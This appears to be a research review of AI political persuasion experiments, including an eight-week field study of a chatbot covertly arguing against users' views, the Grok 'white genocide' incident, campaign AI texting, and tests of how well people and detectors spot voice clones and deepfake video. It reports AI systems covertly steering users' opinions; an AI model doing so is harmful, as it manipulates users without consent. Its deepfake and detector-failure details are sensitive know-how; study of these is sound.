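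People who talked with a pro-Harris AI and people who talked with a pro-Trump AI ended up about 3 points apart on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). Those who initially opposed the AI's candidate moved more. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The closest comparison is with how participants said they would vote. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 after one with the pro-Trump AI.

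The published study also included experiments in Canada and Poland that randomly limited what the AI could do, as the referee had wanted. In Poland, people who talked to the two opposing AIs ended up 9.9 points apart. Lin and colleagues compared these two groups with each other, without a neutral control group, so the gap combines the effects of both AIs. Each AI moved people about 5 points in its own direction, which is about half the effect of a conversation about policy in the British experiments.

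When the Polish AIs had to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank by 7.7 points. When they could not tailor their arguments to the listener, it shrank by 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The first result supports the idea that information drives persuasion, but the instruction also ruled out other forms of reasoned argument, and Chen and colleagues point out that forbidding facts may make a model worse at conversation in general. In all three countries, the AIs that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts.

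### The dispute over personal data

Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked on political campaigns in 2016, made famous the idea that advertisers can sway people by exploiting their personal data. AI makes it much cheaper to tailor messages this way, because a program can write a different one for every voter. Researchers have disagreed about whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive.

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans debated a topic for ten minutes against a person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this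 information than against a human without it. An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance into about 64%. GPT-4 without personal data did not clearly beat humans.

Testing whether the data made the difference requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it directly. The original paper reported that this comparison was statistically significant, but in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The corrected advantage from the data is 49% higher odds, with an interval from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the data may have helped GPT-4 a lot or not at all.

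*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with GPT-4, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on schools with 1,819. They compared a general message, a message tailored to the reader, and two kinds of short conversation. Most of these shifted people's opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly more persuasive than the general message.

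| Study | Task | Personal data | Gain from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Ten-minute debate, 900 people | Six demographic and political facts | 49% higher odds (−3% to 128%) |
| Argyle and colleagues | Single message, two experiments with 3,681 people in all | Personal traits and political beliefs | None clear; gains below about 1.5 pp could go unnoticed |
| Lin and colleagues (Poland) | Chat about candidates, 2,118 people | Stated political preferences | 1.6 pp (−2.9 to 6.0) |
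| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chat about policy, 42,357 people | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | 0.4 pp (0.2 to 0.6) |

These results conflict much less than the dispute suggests. All of them are consistent with a gain of about half a point, which only the largest study could have detected. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of their four main groups, too few to measure a modest difference.

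The tasks may also account for some real differences. In the debates, participants had to argue an assigned side, which tended to harden their opinions, and GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage. Choosing the right argument for a particular opponent could matter more in that little space than in a conversation with room for 25 claims. In a longer conversation, a chatbot can also learn what someone cares about from their replies, so a file of personal data adds less.

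Hackenburg and colleagues offer a more basic explanation, which is that tailoring works only if different people respond best to different messages. If the argument that works best on a young left-wing voter works nearly as well on an elderly conservative, there is little to gain from knowing which one is reading. A campaign that already holds data on voters might still use it for the extra half point, but buying the data for that purpose would rarely make sense. Personal details bring a large gain in phishing, because they make a false message look genuine.

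Other kinds of personal data might be more useful. In four studies with 1,788 people in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. But some of their measures asked people how persuasive a message seemed, which is an unreliable guide to whether it changed their minds.

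The experiments disagree about whether conversation persuades more than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points with a 200-word message and 10.5 points in conversation, a difference that Argyle and colleagues should have been able to detect. The two teams used different models, and the conversations in the Argyle experiments lasted a few minutes at most and made much the same arguments as the single messages. If conversation persuades mainly because it lets an AI give more information, it would have had little advantage in those experiments.

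### Personal data over several days

In all of these experiments, the AI talked with each person only briefly. A system that talks to someone every day could use information from earlier conversations, and *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes how people respond. Each of the 992 participants who completed the study discussed relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI remembered previous conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

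People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the AI or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups, as did the AI's apparent competence. The researchers attribute this to repeated contact, which is plausible, but every group discussed a new topic with an AI each day, so the change in topics could have contributed.

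In the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to follow the AI's advice than those in the group without personalisation. An AI that knows too much too soon may put people off, but the AI with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise must have played a part. People in every group gradually revealed more about themselves, but those whose AI had memory opened up slightly faster, which could help a fraudster. They did not report being more open, so they may not have noticed. The difference in disclosure was not one of the study's main planned tests, and the finding needs repeating.

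The AI in this study gave advice and had no view to promote, so the results show how trust and disclosure develop, but not whether memory helps an AI change someone's mind. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system designed to use memory to persuade people. It records which arguments have worked on a particular person, how receptive they currently are and how they negotiate. This record could be more useful than the person's age or political party because it shows directly how they respond to persuasion.

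## Estimating how many people are reached in ordinary life, and at what cost

A record of which arguments work on someone is useful only while that person keeps talking. In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. In the harm calculation, receiving covers the shares of people reached and engaged, and accepting covers the share who comply. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on AI persuasion has mostly measured acceptance, because experimenters make sure participants receive the message.

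If a conversation moves people 10 points in the laboratory but only one person in 50 has one in ordinary life, the population moves by 0.2 points on average, a fiftieth of the laboratory figure.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that takes sides

Paid experiments could also understate the danger, because people may come to trust a chatbot they use every day, and it could repeat a message for months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested these possibilities in a field experiment between June and October 2026, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One of their reasons was an incident in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. A company that wanted to influence its users could be much subtler.

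The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search and voice, and emailed invitations to almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who joined could bring over their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. For the first four weeks the chatbot had no political instructions, and participants' average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks:

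- For 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It did so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

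Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject. The researchers chose basic income to give covert persuasion a good chance of working, since few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday topics such as jobs and money.

| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions combined (SD) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
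| Same questions, five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes/no vote (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets show 95% intervals. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the combined scale and could easily be zero on the yes/no version. Weekly surveys over the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building up. Covert persuasion therefore had little effect, and possibly none, though the yes/no result alone doesn't rule out a shift of 3 points.

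### Why the covert effect was so small

Part of the reason is that many people never saw the message. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics news story and some suggested economic topics to everyone's platform. By the end, 60% of the group had seen a mention. Other subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer openings. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3%.

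The effect on people who met the message can be estimated by dividing the overall effect, 0.034 SD, by the increase in the share of people who met it. Being in the covert group raised the share who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is a little lower than 60% because some mentions of basic income did not argue for that side. The division gives about 0.067 SD. (The researchers' own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136.) The estimate assumes that the covert instruction had no effect on people who never met such an argument.

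Even among people who encountered the message, the effect was only about a fifth of that of an overt conversation. Lack of exposure accounts for another factor of two, which makes the overall gap between the two methods roughly tenfold.

The covert chatbot had little opportunity to argue. Its sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. If AI persuades by giving people a lot of information, a passing remark should persuade much less. A pilot during the first four weeks supports this, because a hidden instruction worked better when the researchers had chosen the subject. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably, and these people's views moved 0.168 SD relative to those of people who got a balanced account.

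Timing may also have mattered. Participants answered the final questions minutes after the overt conversation, but often weeks after a covert remark. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is only a hint that the covert effect faded quickly.

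More openings did not lead to more persuasion. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but their views changed by similar amounts. A difference of about one conversation is too small to test repetition well, and someone who heard the same argument every day might respond differently.

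Compared with the control group, people in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.12 SD more biased and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages, but the researchers paid them to chat, which may have hidden any wish to leave. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people but also lose more customers.

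The experiment could overestimate or underestimate what a company might achieve. The payments and the choice of subject made persuasion easier than usual. But participants knew they might see persuasive material, and the researchers kept the chatbot restrained and did not train it to persuade.

### How many overt conversations would match it

A company could also openly offer to discuss an issue. If one conversation moves support by 21 points and eight weeks of covert remarks move it by 1 point, the offer would match the total change from the covert remarks if about 1 user in 21 accepted it. The combined scale gives a higher share, about 1 in 11 (0.034 divided by 0.36).

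Both figures are very uncertain because the estimate of the covert effect is very uncertain. About 1 user in 6 would have to accept if the effect is 3.7 points, the top of its interval on the yes/no version, and none would have to if it is zero. The calculation also assumes that people who accept an offer to talk would shift as much as paid participants did, and it doesn't account for the fading of effects seen in earlier experiments.

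### What attention costs

The cost of getting people to talk can be measured directly, and Chen and colleagues did so by buying advertisements. They divided the cost of each view or conversation by the share of people it persuaded:

**cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who are persuaded**

The researchers estimated the share of people persuaded from an experiment about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state university fees. A chatbot conversation and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained after a month. The researchers used the 5-point figure because a campaign doesn't benefit from people who change their minds back before polling day.

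YouTube viewers watch the advertisement before a video much less closely than paid participants do. The researchers therefore assumed that a YouTube advertisement would have only 1% of its experimental effect, or 0.05 points, which is one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views. They made no such reduction for AI.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
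|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | $100 |
| Facebook-style advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 1 in 20 | $74 |
| Same, with $1 for chatting | $2.64 | 1 in 20 | $53 |
| Paid survey website | $2.39 | 1 in 20 | $48 |

Running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation. Almost all the remaining cost came from getting someone to talk to it, so cheaper AI would hardly change the total cost.

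The comparison with advertising depends on the two assumptions about how much of each experimental effect remains in ordinary life. The 1% used for advertising was the lowest answer from a survey of 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%. At 14%, a YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14% of its experimental size, it would cost between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because people recruited through the advertisements engaged with it less than people recruited through the survey website.

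Newer models had an immediate effect of about 20 points on the same immigration question. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost of AI persuasion would fall by about a third. Replacing the 1% assumption with 14% changes the cost much more, so the study is a better guide to the cost of a conversation than of a vote.

The advertisement with a $1 reward reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them, fewer than 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing this advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, while a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and produce 21,000 votes. They conclude that advertising is easier to expand than the chatbot, but by their own estimates the two methods would gain almost the same number of votes per person reached. The survey website is more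 clearly limited in scale, since its 110,000 American users would provide only about 5,500 votes.

A fraudster can afford to pay more per conversation than a campaign can. If a conversation costs $3.68 and one in 100 ends with the victim sending $1,000, the fraudster spends $368 to find each victim and still makes a profit. The cost of reaching people would not stop the scheme on its own, though the advertising platform might reject or remove the invitation.

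### How voters end up talking to AI

Campaigns began paying for AI conversations on a noticeable scale during the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through text messages. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over when somebody replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the systems work from campaign-approved material, record what voters care about, and sometimes try to change their minds. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used them because he wanted to hear from more people, though he is "personally pretty against AI".

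Vector Political, a firm that runs such systems, told NPR in July that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. NPR also reports that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. Together, these rates imply that 0.5–2% of recipients have a long exchange, which would fit the firm's total if it counts only long exchanges as conversations. Tadepalli mentions a campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied.

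On these figures, fewer than 1 recipient in 21 has a conversation anything like those in the experiments. They come from campaigns and companies with a product to sell. A reply doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and many of the exchanges may be closer to a survey than an argument.

Tadepalli looks for an effect in the election results. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, which came to at least $187 million, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If AI persuasion had caused a large swing, the polls should have underestimated Republicans instead. This is evidence against a very large effect, but a shift of half a point would not be detectable in these results. Polls also go wrong for many reasons, and this money paid for advertisements, not conversations.

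In the other route, voters start the conversation, so no outreach is needed. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who asked AI to research their ballots and even choose candidates. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. A person who asks for advice has already completed the receiving step, so any error or bias in the answer will influence them if they accept it.

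Such requests are still a tiny part of what people do with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from 21 to 27 September 2026:

| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Request for a voting recommendation | 0.01% |

The share on the researchers' own platform was similar, with about 0.7% of conversations mentioning the midterms. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which uses other Anthropic data, also found that people seek information rather than recommendations, and seek more of it near elections. The September analysis covers one week, more than a month before the vote, so it probably misses the peak. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reported that election-related activity during the 2024 campaign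 was under 0.5% of use overall and just over 1% in the weeks before the vote.

Claude's users may not be typical either. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated from a survey with the polling firm Ipsos that only about 4% of American adults used Claude in a given week in April 2026. Users of other chatbots might talk about politics more or less often.

A small share of conversations can involve a larger share of people. Suppose everyone has ten chatbot conversations a week, the number that the field experiment paid for. If 0.51% of conversations concern elections, there is one such conversation a week for every 20 users. Up to 5% of users would then discuss the election in a single week, and more would over a whole campaign. Requests for a recommendation would be much rarer, at one a week for every 1,000 users.

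That 5% is close to the 1 in 21 needed to match eight weeks of covert persuasion, but only if the chatbot argued its case in every election conversation, even when someone asked where to vote. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics are probably the most engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. This is probably true of views about famous candidates, but someone asking about an unfamiliar judge or local tax may not have an opinion yet.

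### How people react to political AI

Campaigns that use AI to text voters don't often publicize it. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, told NPR that this was partly to protect their methods and partly because they didn't know how the public would react. North Dakota and California, however, require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant.

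Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested reactions to political outreach among 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that held a different position and wanted to discuss it with them. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an AI chatbot would conduct the conversation, and whether it was meant to inform or persuade.

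On seven-point scales, people in both countries rated AI outreach almost 0.6 points less acceptable than human outreach. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower and were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. But the use of AI had no detectable effect on their willingness to take part. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to having one with an AI.

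The AI penalty therefore mainly harms the campaign's reputation, and so far there is little sign that it reduces reach. But participants were only imagining the contact. Their average stated willingness was close to the middle of the scale, while most people ignore real campaign texts, so stated willingness is a poor guide to reply rates. The penalty also depends on people knowing that they are dealing with AI. A fraudster can hide this and has no reputation to protect.

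### Small effects and close elections

Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, is calm about AI persuasion for reasons besides scarce attention. Another of Simon's articles, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, argues that people hold political views firmly, distrust political messages in general, and will learn to discount chatbots they disagree with, as they already do with newspapers. Simon worries more that careless use of AI by governments, parties and the media will reduce trust in them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found lower ratings for organisations using AI outreach, which gives this worry some support.

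The field experiment supports Simon's point about attention, but even a very small effect could decide a very close election. Suppose 30% of voters used a chatbot that covertly favoured one candidate, and it changed the votes of 1 in 100 of them. That would be 0.3% of all votes, but it would change the gap between the two candidates by 0.6 percentage points, because each changed vote leaves one side and joins the other. However, the 1 in 100 figure comes from an issue on which few people had firm views, and its uncertainty interval includes zero, so the real effect on a contest between well-known candidates would probably be smaller.

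People may start giving chatbots more attention. Epoch AI estimated that weekly use of Claude rose from 3.0% to 4.3% of American adults across three surveys in March and April 2026, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. More users would mean more political conversations even if the share of conversations about politics stayed the same. If one voter in ten asked a chatbot how to vote, and its answers were as persuasive as the overt conversation about basic income, support would shift by about 2 percentage points across the electorate. If the answers instead had the effect of about 2 points that researchers measured for Kamala Harris in 2024, the shift would be about 0.2 points.

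## Testing whether people can recognise cloned voices and faked video

A fraudster who copies the voice or face of someone the victim knows can use trust that already exists, whereas the chatbots in the persuasion experiments had to win people over with arguments. In the harm calculation, a convincing copy could raise both the share of people who engage and the share who comply. The size of the increase depends partly on how often people notice the fake.

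### How the fakes are made

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes three ways to produce an artificial voice. Ordinary text-to-speech reads written words aloud in a voice the system has learned. Voice cloning does the same in the voice of a particular person. An encoder turns a recording of that person into numbers that describe how they sound, and the rest of the system uses those numbers to speak any new text. Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. It keeps a speaker's words and the rise and fall of their pitch, but replaces the sound of their voice with the target's.

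On a live call, voice conversion still needs a person to do the talking. That person can laugh, interrupt and answer questions naturally, but every call takes up a fraudster's time. With cloning from text, either someone types each reply or a language model writes it, in which case the whole call can run without a human operator.

Cloning a voice takes little effort. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using each person's responses to two prompts and a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) collected far more speech for *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, taking at least an hour from YouTube for each of four newsreaders.

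A face swap puts another person's face over that of whoever is on camera, and the new face copies their movements. One public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough for a live swap, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026). Lip synchronisation changes only the mouth, so that a real video of someone appears to match new audio. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) lists a 2024 method of this kind as suitable for real-time use. The newest systems generate an entire scene from a written description or a single image. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used three such systems to make clips for *DF26*. Each clip took between 3 and 33 minutes to generate on a powerful processor, and they used only five seconds of it. That is fast enough for a recorded message but far too slow for a live call.

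| Technique | What it needs | Live calls | Where it still fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice clone reading text | A recording of the target, and words to say | Yes, once the reply is written | Accent on unusual words; personal habits such as a creaky voice |
| Voice conversion | A recording of the target, and a person to talk | Yes | The target's accent |
| Face swap | A photo or a model trained on the target's face, and a person on camera | Yes | Flicker, visible edges, extreme angles, hands in front of the face |
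| Lip synchronisation | Video of the target, and new audio | Some methods | Varies greatly between programs |
| Fully generated video | A description or an image | No | Few visible flaws in the best cases |

The voice problems have a common cause. Sun and colleagues explain that training a system to minimise its average error pushes it towards an average voice, which sounds human but loses some of what makes a person recognisable.

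### Measuring how well people tell them apart

A test has to report both the share of fakes that listeners catch and the share of genuine recordings they accept. A listener who can't tell the two apart can still get a perfect score on one of these measures by calling every recording fake, or every recording genuine.

The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), combines them:

**d′ = z(share of fakes caught) − z(share of genuine recordings called fake)**

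Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who catches 84% of fakes and wrongly flags 16% of genuine recordings therefore has a d′ of about 2. Anyone who flags fakes and genuine recordings at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whether that rate is high or low.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes the largest listening test, an online game in which 1,768 people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real. They made 35,532 judgements, and the fakes came from 138 speech systems. The game repeated the method of *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), which tested 472 people on 13 older systems, so the two sets of results allow a rare comparison over time.

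| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine recordings accepted | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Genuine recordings called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| d′ (calculated from these rates) | 1.21 | 0.92 |

Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more sceptical but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. But the fall in d′ indicates that the 2026 listeners were both more suspicious and worse at telling real speech from fake. If they had only become more suspicious, d′ would have stayed at 1.21, and listeners who flagged 35.9% of genuine clips would have caught about 80% of the fakes, rather than the 71.2% they did catch.

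Some of that decline may come from the recordings, because the two tests used different genuine speech and the newer clips may have been harder to judge. The game also played the most convincing fakes more often, which lowers the share caught. The reported overall accuracy of 68.7% would require about 65% of the judged clips to be fake, although the game was supposed to play fakes half the time. This discrepancy doesn't affect the two separate rates.

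The average over 138 systems probably flatters listeners, because it includes many that a fraudster would have no reason to use. People caught 75–77% of the fakes from two of the more easily detected types of system, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. With the same rate of false alarms, that gives a d′ of about 0.65. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, one of the companies that sell synthetic speech.)

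Practice helped a little. Players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, with no further improvement after about 20. But they were told the correct answer after every clip, unlike people taking an ordinary phone call, and some of the weaker players may have given up early.

### When most calls are genuine

In the game, roughly two in three of the clips that people called fake would really be fake if the mix were even. On a real telephone, nearly all calls are genuine, and this changes the result completely. Suppose that someone receives 10,000 calls, of which 1 in 100 is fake, and judges them as accurately as the 2026 players:

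| | Called fake | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake calls | 71 | 29 | 100 |
| Genuine calls | 3,554 | 6,346 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,625 | 6,375 | 10,000 |

Only 71 of the 3,625 calls that listeners flag, about 2%, are fake. Their suspicion is somewhat informative, since it raises the chance that a call is fake from 1% to 2%. But someone who hung up on every caller they suspected would cut off about 50 genuine callers for every fake one.

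Even a listener who correctly judged 94.5% of genuine calls and 94.5% of fake ones would be right about only 15% of the calls they flagged as fake. For half of the flagged calls to be fake, the listener would have to catch every fake and wrongly flag just 1% of genuine calls. People on the phone also have other clues, such as an unusual request for money, which may be more useful than the sound of the voice.

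### Whether a clone passes for a particular person

Someone who gets a call from their boss is more likely to notice whether the voice sounds like their boss than to ask whether it is synthetic. In a separate test of speaker recognition, Barrington and colleagues played 304 people pairs of short clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not mention that some of the voices were artificial.

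| Pair of clips | Median share of pairs judged to be the same person |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% |
| One real recording and that person's clone | 83% |
| Real recordings of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The last row shows that listeners weren't just saying "same" to everything. They treated a clone much more like a second recording of the real person than like a sound-alike. But the speakers were strangers, and listeners heard the real voice immediately before or after the clone, so the test differs from a phone call in which a parent has to compare the caller's voice with their memory of their daughter's.

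Another 300 people judged whether single clips were real or artificial. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.73. This is close to the d′ of 0.65 for commercial systems in the listening game, and these clones also came from a commercial service.

The clips averaged only about five seconds, and people did better with longer and unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. That is sensible, but their follow-up test had only 30 listeners and could not separate the benefit of length from that of spontaneous speech.

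### Faked video

Shykula and colleagues ran a similar test with video. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. The researchers estimate that about 118 people took part. The same viewers judged the new generated videos and two existing collections of face swaps, lip synchronisation and animated faces.

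| Collection | Fakes caught | Genuine videos accepted | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 1.35 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 1.13 |
| DF26 (generated by 2025–2026 systems) | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |

The paper, subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", describes the 52.6% as barely above chance. This is too pessimistic. The figure would be close to chance if viewers had also called about half of the genuine videos fake, but they called only 24% of them fake. A generated video was therefore more than twice as likely to be called fake as a real one.

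The subtitle is accurate for one system, though, LTX 2.3. When it generated a video from a real opening frame, viewers called the result fake 25.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as they called a genuine video fake. They caught about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6. Each figure is based on little more than 100 answers, but a gap of 50 points is too large to be chance.

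Detection rates for the older techniques varied just as much. Viewers caught 83% of fakes from one lip-synchronisation program and 45% from another. The clips were silent, so viewers could not check whether the lips matched the words, which may be the best clue on a real call.

People did somewhat better in other recent tests. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people caught 72% of faked videos and accepted 79% of real ones. They were equally confident about both, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a fake. In *Is this real?*, people did better than a detection program on video but worse than one on still pictures of faces. According to the University of Florida (2026) summary of that research, people were right about two-thirds of the time on video, while the program performed at chance. On pictures, people performed at chance, and the best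 program result was 97%. Movement seems to help people spot fakes, but the advantage depends on how well the newest systems reproduce it.

### How detectors cope with new fakes

Software can do much better than people at spotting fakes like those it was trained on. The detector in the listening game was right 94.5% of the time. Its training data was partly public, and the game's clips came from public collections, so it may already have been trained on fakes from some of the same systems. A fraudster can choose a newer system that the detector wasn't trained on.

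Researchers often measure detection software by its equal error rate, which is the error rate when the software is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) found rates below 2% for the best voice detectors on a standard test, but above 60% for many detectors on some newer fakes. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that errors rose thirtyfold when a detector was tested on eight speech systems it had not been trained on.

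Video detectors have the same problem. Shykula and colleagues tested nine trained on a collection of fakes from 2019. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. Guessing gives 50%. The nine scored between 76% and 94% on CelebDF++, but between 44% and 70% on the new generated videos. One scored 14% on clips from Grok Imagine, which means it usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

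*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that better software cannot fully solve the problem of detecting faked speech. Training data covers a limited set of speech systems, microphones and recording conditions, while the number of possible combinations keeps growing. As synthetic speech improves, some fakes will also become statistically indistinguishable from some real recordings, particularly when a poor connection has degraded the audio of both.

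Keeping the training data up to date can partly answer the first part of the argument. When Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on videos from one newer generator, its AUC on Grok Imagine rose from 67% to 97%, and its average over all the generators rose from 76% to 82%. However, training on a second generator made almost no difference, and training on a third lowered the average to 72%. New examples can help a lot, but it is hard to predict which ones will. The second part of the argument is harder to answer, although people's failure to spot a fake doesn't mean that software will fail too. The LTX videos that viewers couldn't distinguish from real ones were among the easier fakes for several detectors.

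Voice detectors are harder to use on a live call because most need the entire recording before they start (*Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, 2026). They can also mistake genuine speech for fake if the audio has been altered. In *AUDDT* (2025), a detector labelled 82% of real recordings as fake after software had enhanced the sound. A detector could therefore flag a genuine caller who is using a noise filter.

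A detector has one advantage on video calls, because it can prompt the person to do something that is difficult for a live face swap to copy. Firc and colleagues tested this in 108 sessions with six volunteers, who appeared either as themselves or behind a live face swap. Their detector had not been trained on either of the two face-swapping programs. Its AUC was 88% while people held still and 99% over a random series of movements, such as turning the head or covering part of the face.

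How well detection worked depended on the movement. Against one of the programs, covering part of the face made detection slightly worse than holding still, probably because that program has a feature that keeps hands and other objects visible. Timing also helped somewhat, since genuine users typically took 3.1 seconds to complete an action, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two swaps.

The complete system let through 2 of 72 fake sessions and rejected 4 of 36 genuine ones. At those rates, if 1 session in 100 were fake, only about 8% of the rejected sessions would be fake. That might be acceptable for opening a bank account, where a rejected customer can try again, but not for interrupting ordinary calls. The test used six volunteers, which is too few to show how the system would perform for the public, and the researchers didn't test whether a human on the other end would have noticed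 the swap.

### How the test changes the answer

Gohsen and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of voice fakes and found average accuracies from 16% to 80%. The lowest was for clips that mixed real and synthetic speech. Because the range is so wide, a single detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

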